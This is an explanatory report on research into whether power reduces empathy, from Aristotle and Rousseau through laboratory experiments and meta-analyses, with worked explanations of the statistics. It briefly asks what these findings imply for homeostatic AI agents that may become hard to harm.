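# Power, status and the decline of empathy, and what they suggest about machines that become hard to harm

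## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The psychology of power is the study of how having power over others, or being subject to it, changes how people think, feel and act. Its best-known claim is that power reduces empathy. On this view, people who gain power attend less to what others see and think, read others' feelings less accurately, and care less when others suffer. Psychologists have tested versions of the claim since the 1970s, often on students made to feel powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory, and sometimes on people who differ in real rank or wealth. The 2023 review *On power and its corrupting effects* states the claim in its strongest form, listing less concern and compassion, more mistakes about the emotion in faces and voices, and a weaker response in the brain's motor system to the sight of someone else moving. Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on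 implicit attitudes toward violence*, repeat the claim but add that under some conditions power seems to make people judge others more accurately and become more willing to help them.

One old explanation for why power would reduce empathy is that powerful people feel safe, and people who feel safe from a misfortune do not feel for those who suffer it. This explanation now matters outside psychology because some researchers want to build machines whose own exposure to harm would lead them to care about people. Such a machine might become very hard to harm as it grew more capable. If the explanation is right about people, there is at least some reason to worry about the machine.

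### Pity and safety in Aristotle and Rousseau

In the *Rhetoric* (book 2, chapter 8), Aristotle explains to public speakers which listeners they can move to pity. He defines pity as pain at the sight of a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it, and that we might expect to befall ourselves or a friend soon. He says people who imagine themselves immensely fortunate lack this expectation, because they count safety from evil among the good things they possess, and so they feel something closer to insolence instead of pity.

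Aristotle also says that people completely ruined by misfortune do not feel pity, because they think nothing worse can happen to them, and neither do people in a panic, because they are too taken up with themselves. Those who do feel it stand between these extremes: people who have suffered something and come through, the old, the weak, the educated (who take long views), and anyone with parents, a wife or children to lose. So on his account, more exposure to harm brings more pity only up to a point, after which it brings less.

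Aristotle is talking about what people believe, so a king who is about to lose his throne but hasn't heard the news will be as pitiless as a secure one. The evil also need only threaten "some friend of ours", so a man whom nothing could hurt might still pity strangers if he loved somebody who could be hurt.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the political version of the point in book 4 of *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education that follows one imaginary boy. Kings have no pity on their people, he writes, "because they never expect to be ordinary men." The rich are hard on the poor because they have no fear of becoming poor, and nobles look down on commoners because no nobleman will ever be one. As something like a test case, he says the Turks are kinder than the French because, under arbitrary government, no one's rank or wealth is secure and a person who gives alms today may have to beg tomorrow.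 He gives no evidence for this traveler's stereotype, but it is sensible to compare people who are equally rich and differ in how safe their riches are. Rousseau wants the boy's tutor to make him feel, and not merely recite, that he could one day have kidney disease or be in an Algerian galley. He answers the objection that this will make the boy timid by saying that he would rather make him kind first.

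Rousseau had other explanations that are easily confused with this one. A few pages earlier, he argues that people attach themselves to one another out of need, and that he cannot see how someone who needed nothing could love anything. That claim is about independence rather than safety. A little later, he says that we pity people only as far as we think they feel their troubles, and that the rich comfort themselves by supposing the poor too stupid to feel much. On that account, a rich man could be terrified of poverty and still feel no pity. Rousseau also did not always tie pity to fear for oneself. Warner (2016), in *Pity and Human Weakness*, quotes the earlier *Discourse on Inequality*, where pity is an "innate repugnance" to seeing a fellow human suffer. The two views may be compatible if pity is an inborn capacity that imagination has to activate, but the *Discourse* does not seem to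 make pity depend on expecting misfortunes of one's own.

Stripped down, the argument that Aristotle and the Rousseau of *Emile* share goes like this:

1. People pity a misfortune only if they believe that something like it could happen to them (Aristotle adds: or to someone close to them).
2. People with enough power, wealth or luck stop believing that it could.
3. So people with enough power, wealth or luck stop pitying that misfortune.

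The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise makes a very strong claim, which conflicts with the views of David Hume and Martha Nussbaum. Hume thought that humane feeling would bind us even to creatures too weak ever to threaten us, and Nussbaum holds that the thought "this could be me" helps compassion but isn't necessary for it. The second premise is false of many powerful people. A dictator who sleeps in a different house every night does not feel safe, and a king can still get kidney stones.

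The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to the premises. Powerful people might care less because they are busy, or because they no longer need anything from the people below them. Experiments on power would then give the results Aristotle would predict, but they would not be evidence that safety reduces concern. It therefore helps to have a separate word, vulnerability, for how easily and how badly something can harm an agent. Vulnerability-grounded concern is concern for others that an agent has because it can be harmed itself. The first premise is in effect that all human pity is of this kind. The machines discussed here would have such concern by design. The usual proposal is a homeostatic agent, an artificial agent that receives reward for keeping internal quantities, such as its energy, near set levels.

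### Power, status and class

In ordinary speech, "powerful" covers the rich, the admired, the people in charge and the people nobody can push around. According to *The Position-Reputation-Information (PRI) scale of individual prestige*, the sociologist Max Weber separated some of these by dividing social position into class (wealth), status (honor) and party (political power). The research on empathy needs a slightly different division.

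| Term | Meaning | Someone who has it and little of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Control over resources or outcomes that other people need | An airport security officer who can make a traveler miss a flight |
| Personal power | Freedom from other people's influence | A smallholder with no debts, no boss and no employees |
| Status | The respect and admiration a person receives from others | A revered monk who owns nothing and obeys his abbot |
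| Social class | Standing in income, education and occupation | A well-paid junior lawyer who commands nobody and works whenever the partners call |

The definitions of power and status come from Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*. They treat power as a relation between people. A manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want a place, and has less if they can get the same thing elsewhere. A subordinate with rare technical skill can have power over a supervisor. Status exists entirely in other people's opinion. Each often leads to the other, since people trust those they respect with budgets and sometimes respect those who hold budgets, but a person can have one without the other. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, give reimbursement clerks, prison guards and airport security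 as examples of people with power but little respect.

*Redefining power in social psychology* (Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie, 2025) describes a study of 70 cultures and more than 18,000 people in which power and status were nearly the same thing in some societies and unconnected in others. The paper also argues that defining power as control over resources captures only one of several dimensions and misses, for instance, the strength that a poor community draws from solidarity. The objection is fair, but this report uses the narrower definition because nearly all the experiments on empathy do.

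Personal power needs the most care, because it comes closest to Aristotle's safety. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009), in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, distinguished social power, which is power over other people, from personal power, which is freedom from them. They argued that the two can have opposite effects on behavior. Stapel is notorious for scientific fraud, but *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes a statement by Lammers that the investigating committee cleared all of his work with Stapel on power. Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, built a questionnaire on the same distinction, with items such as "People take orders from me" for social power and "Others have little to no say regarding what I do" for personal power. Among 275 students, the two sets of answers were almost uncorrelated, though the correlation varied between samples. Kim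 and May criticize the usual experiments for mixing the two kinds of power.

Even personal power is not the same as being safe from harm. The smallholder in the table takes orders from nobody but could still lose everything to a dry summer. A well-guarded child prince can be quite safe without being free at all. Almost none of the standard measures of power cover harm.

Researchers measure class objectively, by household income and schooling, as *Effect of Socioeconomic Status on Altruistic Behavior in Chinese Middle School Students* describes, or they ask people to place themselves on a ladder of social standing. The place people choose is their subjective social status. These measures can give different results. A graduate student with a small stipend and professors for parents might score low on income, high on education and anywhere on the ladder.

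### Four things that go by the name of empathy

Definitions of empathy tend to combine several abilities. *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, for example, defines it as the ability to share and understand other people's emotional states. Sharing an emotion is different from understanding it, and neither is the same as caring about the person who feels it.

Suppose a landlady visits a tenant who owes two months' rent. She has already dropped the eviction, but her letter saying so has not arrived, and the tenant can see a van behind her that he thinks is the bailiffs'. Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows or thinks, and she does it if she realises that he can see the van and does not know about the letter. Empathic accuracy is how correctly a person identifies what another feels, and she shows it if she can tell that he is frightened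 rather than angry. Affect sharing is feeling something like what the other person feels, as she does if her own stomach tightens. She feels empathic concern, or compassion, if she wants things to go better for him.

She could lose any one of these and keep the others. Without perspective-taking, she cannot understand why he looks frightened, because she knows he won't be evicted and doesn't realize that he doesn't know it. She still sees his fear, feels uneasy herself and wants it to stop. Without accuracy, she knows what he can see and what he has not read, but mistakes his clipped answers for rudeness. She still tenses up along with him and wishes him well. Without affect sharing, she understands him and wants to help but stays calm, as a good emergency doctor does. Without concern, she understands his fear and feels a twinge of it herself, but she doesn't care about his welfare and raises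 the rent.

The old argument about kings is about concern, or caring whether other people are all right. An experiment in which powerful people misread photographs of faces does not directly test that argument. Neither does one that records motor resonance, which is activity in a person's own motor system while watching someone else act and is far from concern. Some measures do not fit neatly into any of the four parts. For example, Guo and Yun asked students to rate statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions," but a student who feels very sensitive can still misread everyone's emotions.

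### How researchers make people feel powerful

The most common method is the recall prime, a short writing task. In *Closing the gender gap in competitiveness through priming*, one group wrote about a situation in which they had control over another person, and a second group about a situation in which someone else had control over them. When asked to rate from 1 to 9 how powerful they had been in that situation, the first group averaged 6.22 and the second 3.41. These ratings show that people followed the instructions, but not that they felt powerful after writing. Guo and Yun instead asked people how they felt at that moment ("Right now, I feel powerful") and found a much smaller gap, 4.26 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale. Since 2016 psychologists have argued over whether the recall prime works as intended.

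The recall task has a second problem, which is that it changes two kinds of power at once. The high-power group remembers controlling others, which is social power, while the low-power group remembers being controlled, which is a lack of personal power. Leach, Weick and Lammers separated the two in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* by using four writing tasks (controlling others, not controlling others, being free of others' control, being under it) and a neutral one about the last trip to buy groceries. When they pooled their results with earlier data, people who wrote about controlling others remembered far more say over their own fate than people who wrote about being under someone's control, but about as much as people who wrote about buying groceries. On that evidence, much of the gap in freedom between the usual two groups comes from the low-power group. Without a neutral group, researchers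 cannot tell whether power lowered empathy or powerlessness raised it.

In other, subtler primes, people may unscramble sentences or search for words such as "authority" in a grid of letters. These tasks can be too subtle to have any effect. In one pretest reported in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, the group that unscrambled high-power sentences felt no more powerful than the low-power group. The researchers dropped the task and instead had people imagine either choosing a flatmate for a large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one.

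Assigned roles give people some actual control, though only for half an hour. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* mentions the standard version, in which one participant plays a boss and another plays an employee. Fast and colleagues used a more elaborate version with 213 students. Each student was told about a partner and chose what that partner had to do to enter a draw for $50, with options ranging from telling a joke to barking like a dog. Half of the students held a role that other students supposedly admired, and half held one that others supposedly looked down on. High-power students learned that the partner had no such control over them, while low-power students learned that the partner could remove them from the draw in return.

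Everyone in this experiment could set tasks for their partner, and what the researchers called power was mostly freedom from reprisal. Students who had that freedom and a despised role chose the largest number of degrading tasks, an average of 1.12 out of a possible five. Those with the same freedom and an admired role chose 0.67, which was not reliably more than the low-power groups chose. Safety from reprisal did not by itself make people nasty. This counts against a simple reading of Rousseau, although choosing to humiliate a stranger is not quite the same as failing to pity one.

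Finally, researchers can use real rank. They may compare managers with the people they manage, which is realistic but doesn't show whether the job changed the managers or a certain sort of person gets the job. They may also build on rank that people already hold. In *The Source of Power Matters*, men in a military setting imagined a woman of lower or higher rank than their own, and felt somewhat more powerful when she ranked lower (2.9 against 2.2 out of 7). Their general sense of themselves as powerful people did not change. Questionnaires treat that general sense as a lasting trait. "Power" can mean this trait, the passing feeling or the actual position, so it helps to check which one a study means.

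### Reading the numbers

Most of the results are reported as an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals within a group spread around their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the experiment by Guo and Yun, 74 students who recalled having power rated their empathy at 4.14 on average, and 72 who recalled lacking it rated theirs at 5.33. The standard deviation was about 0.82, so d is 1.19 divided by 0.82, or 1.45. With a d that size, a randomly chosen student from the low-power group would score higher than one from the high-power group about 85% of the time. With a d of 0.2, that would happen about 56% of the time.

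A d of 1.45 is very large for a few minutes of writing, and the same task changed how powerful the students felt by a d of only 0.55. If the task affected empathy only by changing how powerful they felt, its effect on empathy should not be so much larger than its effect on felt power. It seems likely that something else also contributed. Writing about a time when someone else was in control may stir up other feelings, or students may have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

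A correlation, r, describes how closely two measurements go together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Leach and colleagues found an r of .21 among 266 students between feeling influential over others and feeling in control of one's own life. The two feelings are linked, but only weakly, since either one accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the other.

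A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well; 95 percent intervals come from a method that captures the true value 95 times in a hundred. For the military men in *The Source of Power Matters*, the d for felt power was 0.47, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.73, so an effect of zero fits the data badly. Wide intervals call for more caution. Leach and colleagues report that people who recalled having control over others did not recall having more say over their own fate than people who recalled lacking such control. The difference was 0.15, on a measure closely related to d, but the interval ran from −0.47 to 0.77, which is compatible with no difference or a fairly large one in either direction.

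A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether it gets the same result. The first experiment of Lammers, Stoker and Stapel had 113 participants. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated it with 295 and partly reproduced the effects on stereotyping, but not those on people's readiness to act and pursue rewards.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. In a small example, Leach and colleagues pooled results from 298 new participants with those from 498 participants in earlier experiments. Pooling reduces chance errors but not errors that the studies share. If journals publish striking results and researchers leave dull ones unpublished, the average of the published results will be too high.

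## 1972 to 2025: why the powerful might attend less to others

In an experiment published in 1972 as *Does Power Corrupt?*, the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes the design. All the supervisors had to motivate their workers by whatever means they had. Half also had formal powers, such as raising or cutting a worker's pay or transferring the worker elsewhere, while the other half could only talk to their workers.

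The supervisors with formal powers mostly used them. Only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker (16 percent) relied on persuasion, while the supervisors without powers used persuasion every time because it was their only option. Kipnis then asked the supervisors about their workers' abilities and value to the company, and whether they would rehire or promote them. Those with powers gave lower ratings, and the more often they had tried to influence their workers, the less they valued them. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, whereas those with powers tended to attribute it to something external, like pay. Of the supervisors with powers, 35 percent said they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 percent of those without. The two groups did not differ in self-esteem,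 so power doesn't seem to have worked by making the supervisors think more of themselves.

Some of this may be ordinary reasoning. A supervisor who promises a raise and then sees output go up has a decent reason to credit the raise. People who control what others get can't easily tell what those others would have done anyway, so they could come to think less of their workers without caring less about them. Kipnis measured supervisors' opinions of the workers and their wish for the workers' company, not perspective-taking, empathic accuracy, affect sharing or concern. The study didn't test vulnerability either, because the two groups of supervisors differed in what they could do to the workers, not in what anyone could do to the supervisors.

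The experiment was also small. With 14 people in each group, 35 percent and 79 percent are about five people and eleven, and a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty even if the powers made no difference. Later writers have sometimes drawn broad conclusions from it. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, a paper on whether power over others does more damage than control over one's own life, cites Kipnis for the claim that power reduces "the willingness to maintain close relationships", but an invitation to drink a Coke with a stranger is weak evidence for that.

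MacLellan could find no published repeat of the experiment, and the specialists he wrote to knew of none, so he tried one himself with seven students. They sent emails to two invented workers who were supposedly solving sudoku puzzles in the next room. MacLellan counted only two uses of formal power in 28 messages, both threats of punishment, and suggested that management had become gentler since 1972. But he also reports that every student with formal powers offered the workers a two-dollar raise, which was one of those powers. The contrast with Kipnis might have disappeared if he had counted raises, and a sample of seven is too small to settle much in any case.

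### Fiske: people study those they depend on

Kipnis showed what some supervisors did but did not really explain why power should have that effect. One explanation starts from dependence. Magee and Galinsky's view that power is a relation between people goes back at least to the sociologist Richard Emerson in 1962. Pratto (2020) describes the role of need in this relation, noting that if each party needs the other equally, neither has more power.

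Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, turned this into a theory of attention. People study others closely when their own outcomes depend on them. An employee's pay and hours depend on the boss, so the employee learns to read the boss's moods. The boss's outcomes depend much less on any one employee, so the boss does not need to pay the same attention. A boss with twenty employees and a budget to manage may also be unable to. Fiske adds that people with a strong need to dominate may not want to look closely at those below them. In all three cases, the powerful fill the gaps with stereotypes, which then help justify keeping the same people in charge.

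On this theory, powerful people should be worse at perspective-taking and at reading feelings, because both take attention. Any effect on concern would be indirect. A boss can't feel sorry about trouble she never noticed, but if an employee bursts into tears in her office, Fiske's argument gives no reason to think she will care less than anyone else would. It also suggests that giving powerful people a reason to look would be a fairly easy remedy. MacLellan recounts an experiment by Overbeck and Park (2001) in which people played professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting. The "professors" later remembered more of the details than the "students", possibly because they felt responsible for how things went. A few emails would not have overloaded anybody, so the result is compatible with Fiske's theory if responsibility can motivate people to pay attention, as dependence usually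 does. But it does count against any simple rule that power makes people inattentive.

Vulnerability plays a limited part here. The employee watches the boss because the boss can hurt him. Fiske would expect a waiter whose shifts depend on the head chef to know a lot about the chef and very little about the dishwasher, who can't do anything to him. Aristotle would expect the waiter's fear of losing his job to make him pity a dishwasher who has just lost his. Evidence that people pay attention to those who can harm them doesn't show that vulnerability makes them pity fellow sufferers.

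### Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson: approach and inhibition

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) presented a broader theory, which came to dominate the field. It defines power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. It distinguishes power from status, authority (power that comes with an official role) and dominance (behavior aimed at getting power).

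Keltner and colleagues take their mechanism from research on motivation. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray had distinguished an approach system, which drives animals and people toward rewards, from an inhibition system, which makes them stop and check for danger. Keltner and colleagues argue that powerful people live among more rewards and have more freedom, so their approach system is more active. People without power face more threats, punishment and social constraint, so they are more inhibited. They then predict how each state affects feeling, attention, thought and action.

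| | More power | Less power |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | More positive emotion | More negative emotion |
| Attention | Rewards | Threats, punishment and other people's interests |
| View of people | Others as a means to one's own ends | Oneself as a means to others' ends |
| Thinking | Automatic, with snap judgments | Controlled and deliberate |
| Behavior | Freer, more consistent, more often socially inappropriate | Inhibited |

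The table's closest entries to empathy, which it does not list by name, are about attention and about treating people as means. In a 2000 draft, Keltner and colleagues said that powerful people attend to "features of others that satisfy personal goals", so they may look at people closely but selectively. A sales director, for example, might know exactly which of her staff can close a deal but not that one of them is getting divorced.

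People without power should pay more attention to others, but they may still misread them. *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) cites a 2002 study by Anderson and Berdahl in which powerful people underestimated how much negative emotion their subordinates felt toward them, while people with little power overestimated it in their bosses. These errors are what one would expect if powerful people were too relaxed about threats and people with little power were too alert to them.

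Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *Power, distress, and compassion*, extended this theory to compassion. They predicted that powerful people would feel less distress and less compassion when someone else was distressed. If power turns people's attention away from others and frees them from social constraints, then other people's suffering should affect them less. This is a sensible reading, but the same theory can also support the opposite prediction. If power frees people to act on their inclinations, then kind people with power should be kinder. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh had already found something like this in 2001, in an experiment that MacLellan summarizes. Students with power divided work between themselves and absent partners. Those who generally thought of relationships as exchanges gave their partners more of the work, and those who felt responsible for others' needs took more of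 it themselves. Galinsky and colleagues add that the two groups did not differ in this way when they lacked power.

Safety has a clearer place in this theory than in Fiske's, since Keltner and colleagues make threat one of the causes. They also expect the effects of power to depend on how stable it is and how threatened the person feels. A dictator who expects a coup should therefore fit the left-hand column less closely than one who feels secure, which is close to Rousseau's comparison of the French and the Turks. But in this theory powerful people have more rewards, more freedom and fewer threats all at once, so if they are less compassionate, any of the three could be responsible.

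It also isn't obvious that threat makes people care about others. In the theory, it makes them anxious, watchful and inhibited, and they notice other people's interests because other people can hurt them. A courtier may follow the king's moods closely and still wish him harm. Aristotle thought that people in a panic were too preoccupied with themselves to pity anyone, and the theory could well imply the same, since it holds that threat draws attention toward danger.

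### Magee and Smith: needing less and feeling further away

Magee and Smith (2013), in *The social distance theory of power*, also start from dependence, but use it to explain how close people feel to each other rather than how much attention they pay. They argue that if an employee needs her manager more than he needs her, she will feel closer to him than he feels to her.

Magee and Smith then draw on research showing that people tend to picture distant things abstractly and near ones in detail. Someone might think of a holiday next year as "a rest", but of a holiday tomorrow in terms of a passport, a taxi and care for the cat. Magee and Smith argue that powerful people also think more abstractly because they feel further from others. For example, a manager planning layoffs may think about restructuring, while the employee thinks about the mortgage.

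Of the three theories, this one has the most direct implications for empathy. Magee and Smith use it to predict which emotions people feel and how well they infer and respond to others' mental states. More distance should mean less effort to work out what others think and a weaker response to what they feel. A person could presumably still understand a distant sufferer well, but would have less reason to try.

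The theory is less clear about people at the bottom of a hierarchy. Needing others ought to bring a person closer to them, but Foulk, De Pater and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's Lonely at the Bottom (Too)* that earlier research, which mostly studied the powerful, led to contradictory predictions about how powerless employees see others. Their title suggests that powerlessness may isolate people as well. That would fit Aristotle's view that completely ruined people don't feel pity.

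In Magee and Smith's account, how close one person feels to another depends on whether he needs him, not on vulnerability as such. Suppose a landowner and his gardener both have bad hearts. The landowner can easily hire another gardener, so Magee and Smith would expect him to feel distant from this one, however much he fears dying. Aristotle would expect him to pity the gardener for having a heart attack, because he might have one himself next week. Now suppose a king whom nobody can harm has only one decent chess partner in the country. Magee and Smith would expect him to feel some closeness to that partner, but the argument from safety gives no reason to expect it.

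This is a modern version of Rousseau's other argument, that people attach themselves to one another out of need. The difference matters for machines too, because a homeostatic agent could be very hard to damage and still need people to supply it with electricity, or it could be fragile and need nobody. If Magee and Smith have found the right cause, we should watch how much the agent needs people.

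### The 2025 test of approach and inhibition

Psychologists tested Keltner and colleagues' predictions one at a time for two decades before anyone pooled the results. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues did so in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (*Psychological Bulletin*, October 2025), combining 1,712 effect sizes from 813 separate samples and 269,534 participants. They asked whether power goes with more automatic thinking, positive emotion, disinhibited behavior and attention to rewards, and with less controlled thinking, negative emotion, inhibited behavior and attention to threats. They conclude that the evidence supports the theory well. The associations on the approach side were larger than those on the inhibition side, and power seemed to influence behavior mainly through people's feelings and less through attention and thinking.

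This evidence is extensive, but none of the eight outcomes is empathy. "Disinhibited behavior" covers kind acts as well as cruel ones. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that Sabey's review linked power to helping others, speaking up, aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. "Power is like caffeine," Sabey told the school, meaning that it strengthens whatever is already there. Because the theory is supported whether powerful people help more or bully more, accepting it does not settle whether they care less about others.

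The result about feelings could even mislead someone looking for evidence on empathy. In the school's account, people with power are happier and prouder, and people without it are more fearful, nervous and distressed. Someone who feels less distress in general will probably report less of it after hearing a sad story. An experiment that measures empathy by reported distress could then find that power lowers empathy, even if the powerful listeners wanted to help just as much.

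The most relevant finding for the argument about safety is that power increased attention to rewards more than it reduced attention to threats. The effect on threats, which is the part of the theory most like Aristotle's, is therefore the weaker one. Even a strong effect would show only that powerful people worry less about threats. None of the eight outcomes measures whether people who worry less about threats also care less about others.

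In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) pooled 261 effect sizes from 154 Chinese and English papers. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of .20 between power and approach behavior, and of −.14 between power and inhibition behavior. They count altruism and helping as inhibition, because these involve attention to others, but they count perspective-taking as approach. Whether the theory holds is therefore weak evidence about empathy, since it would be supported both if powerful people helped less and if they took other people's perspectives more.

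Most of this research concerns people who felt powerful, including students who had just been asked to recall a time when they had power. Only five samples measured how real position or rank related to inhibition behavior, and they showed a positive correlation of .09. Five samples are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they give some reason not to assume that feeling powerful and holding power have the same effects.

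Wei and Jiao also report a result for altruism, helping, donating, trust and similar behavior, based on 41 samples with 9,350 people. The correlation with power was −.07, with a confidence interval from −.15 to just above zero. Taken at face value, power accounts for about half a percent of the variation in how much people help. But the results varied widely across samples. Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation lies between −.37 and .23 in 80% of settings, so powerful people probably help noticeably less than others in some settings and noticeably more in others.

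## 2006 to 2011: experiments in which power reduced empathy

To test these theories, psychologists needed people who differed in power but in as little else as possible. Real bosses are a poor choice because they usually have more decisions to make than their staff, so a boss who overlooks somebody's feelings may just be busy. Adam Galinsky, then at Northwestern University's business school, made this point to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He and his colleagues instead used the recall prime, in which some students write about having power over someone and others write about someone having power over them. The first group should have no more on their minds than the second. If the two groups then treat other people's points of view differently, the reason is unlikely to be overwork, which is part of Fiske's explanation.

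Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, reported four such experiments and a correlational study.

### What other people see, know and feel

In the first experiment, 57 students drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it so that it read correctly either from their own point of view, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or from an onlooker's.

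| | Readable to themselves | Readable to an onlooker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled having power | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Recalled lacking power | 4 | 29 | 33 |

Most students in both groups drew the E so that it looked the right way round to the onlooker. But a third of those who recalled having power drew it the right way round for themselves, compared with about an eighth of the others.

A chi-square test measures how surprising that gap would be if power made no difference. Twelve of the 57 students (21 percent) drew the E for themselves, so if power had no effect we would expect about 5.05 of them in the high-power group and 6.95 in the low-power group. The real counts differ from the expected ones by 2.95 in all four cells. Squaring 2.95, dividing by each cell's expected count and adding the results gives 1.72 + 1.25 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 3.8. The p-value, which is the probability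 of a gap at least this large by chance alone, is about .05. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05, so this one is borderline.

If one more student in the high-power group had drawn the E from their own perspective, p would be about .02, and if one fewer had, it would be about .11. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about .10 for the actual data. The published analysis also accounted for gender and handedness, which can raise or lower a borderline p-value.

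*Losing Touch* (2009), an article for managers that Galinsky's business school published in Kellogg Insight, reported that the powerful students were "three times more likely" to draw the E so that it read correctly from their own point of view. The ratio in the sample was 2.75, but the data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from slightly below 1 to about 8.

Someone who draws the letter for an onlooker may also be worrying about how she looks, rather than thinking about what the onlooker sees. A student who has just remembered someone having power over her could well be more self-conscious than usual.

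The two email experiments are closer to perspective-taking as defined here. Students imagined going with a colleague to a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended, and having a bad time. The next day the colleague emailed the friend to say that the food was great. The students knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend had only the email. Students who had recalled having power were more inclined to think that the friend would see the sarcasm, overlooking that the friend didn't know what they knew. The effects were fairly large, with d values of 0.77 and 0.68. With effects of that size, a randomly chosen high-power student would be more prone to this mistake than a randomly chosen low-power student about 70 percent of the time.

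The E experiment and the two email experiments all lacked a neutral group, so they can't show which group changed. Perhaps power had no effect, and remembering a bad boss made the low-power students unusually alert to how a message can be misunderstood.

Only the face-reading experiment had a neutral comparison group. Students looked at 24 photographs of faces and decided whether each showed happiness, sadness, fear or anger. Those who had recalled having power made 4.54 errors on average, against 3.11 in the neutral group, or about 81 percent correct against 87 percent. Because the powerful students did worse than the neutral group, this experiment is better evidence that power itself does harm. It is still a single experiment on photographs, and the gap is about one and a half faces. Students who had just recalled being in charge may also have put less effort into a dull task.

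In the correlational study, people who generally felt powerful described themselves as less inclined to take other people's perspectives. This doesn't show that feeling powerful was the cause, since such people might differ from others in many other ways.

Judith Hall, a psychologist at Northeastern University who studies how people read nonverbal behavior, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that relying on experiments was also a weakness. People don't get real positions at random, and they may rise partly because they are good at reading others. Her own research suggested that higher-status people were better at this. Hall and Galinsky could both be right. If socially skilled people tend to get promoted and promotion then makes them a little less attentive, managers could still read faces better than the people they manage.

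None of the five studies measured concern for others. Galinsky's example of the problem was an airline chief executive who accepted a large raise while voting to cut the pilots' pay. Such an executive may not know how the pilots will react, or may know and not care. The experiments with emails and photographs are relevant only to the first possibility.

The studies did not vary vulnerability either. Every student was equally safe, and neither the friend in the email story nor the people in the photographs could harm them. But Galinsky did give powerful people a reason to take other perspectives, which is that people whose views a boss ignores feel betrayed and may want revenge. That reason wouldn't apply to a boss whom revenge couldn't harm.

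### Listening to a stranger's suffering

Van Kleef and colleagues came closer to testing the old argument about kings, because they measured compassion while one person told another about something painful. They recruited 118 students at a large university in the western United States and paired each with a stranger of the same sex. The partners sat about two feet apart, wearing heart monitors, and the experimenter left the room.

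Before talking, the students filled in a questionnaire about how powerful they felt, with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want" and "My ideas and opinions are often ignored" (reverse-scored). Each then spent three minutes writing about an event from the past five years that had caused great emotional pain. They took turns describing these events for about five minutes each, and the listener could ask questions. Thirty percent of the conversations were about mortality, such as a close friend's terminal illness. Another 20 percent were about breakups and other conflicts with partners, and 18 percent were about family troubles such as divorce.

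After each turn, the talker rated how disturbed, distressed and troubled they had felt. Listeners rated their own distress in the same way, and also rated how touched, compassionate and sympathetic they had felt. Van Kleef and colleagues then tested whether listeners' reactions rose with the talker's distress. In the table below, a value of .36 means that when a talker was one standard deviation more distressed, the listener's distress was about .36 standard deviations higher.

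| Listener's reaction | Lower felt power | Higher felt power |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | .36 | −.02 |
| Compassion | .31 | −.19 |
| Heart measure of emotion regulation | −.22 | .37 |

Listeners who felt less powerful were more distressed and more compassionate when the talker was more distressed. Among listeners who felt more powerful, neither reaction rose with the talker's distress. (The −.19 is not reliably different from zero, so it does not show that they cared less about people who suffered more.) Two coders who did not know the hypotheses watched the recordings and judged that the more powerful listeners had heard somewhat more intense stories, so milder stories do not explain the difference.

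Van Kleef and colleagues summarize this as powerful participants feeling less distress and less compassion. Strictly, the analysis measures how closely their feelings followed the talker's. A listener who felt equally sorry for everyone would also produce a flat line, even though failing to respond to the talker's state isn't the same as not caring.

Van Kleef and colleagues compared students who felt very powerful in their relationships with students who felt moderately powerful, rather than powerless. The average felt-power score was 5.19 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.93. They calculated the lower-power figures for someone one standard deviation below average, which is 4.26, just above the middle of the scale.

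### Why the powerful listeners reacted less

The researchers considered three explanations for the differences, one of which was mood. Students who felt powerful were already happier, less distressed and less compassionate before anyone spoke, but adjusting for this did not shrink the differences.

Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that powerful listeners noticed the talker's distress as much as other listeners did but were less moved by it. The face-reading experiment would suggest instead that they failed to notice it, but when listeners guessed how distressed the talker was, both groups were about equally poor judges. Their guesses correlated with the talker's own rating at .24 in the lower-power half of the sample and .22 in the higher-power half.

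This conclusion is a little too firm. With about 59 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a real difference of .3 between the two correlations. A second test, which used the full range of power scores, pointed toward worse judgment among the powerful (−.14, p = .15) but was too imprecise to be conclusive. So the study gives no good evidence that powerful people misread distress, but it doesn't rule it out.

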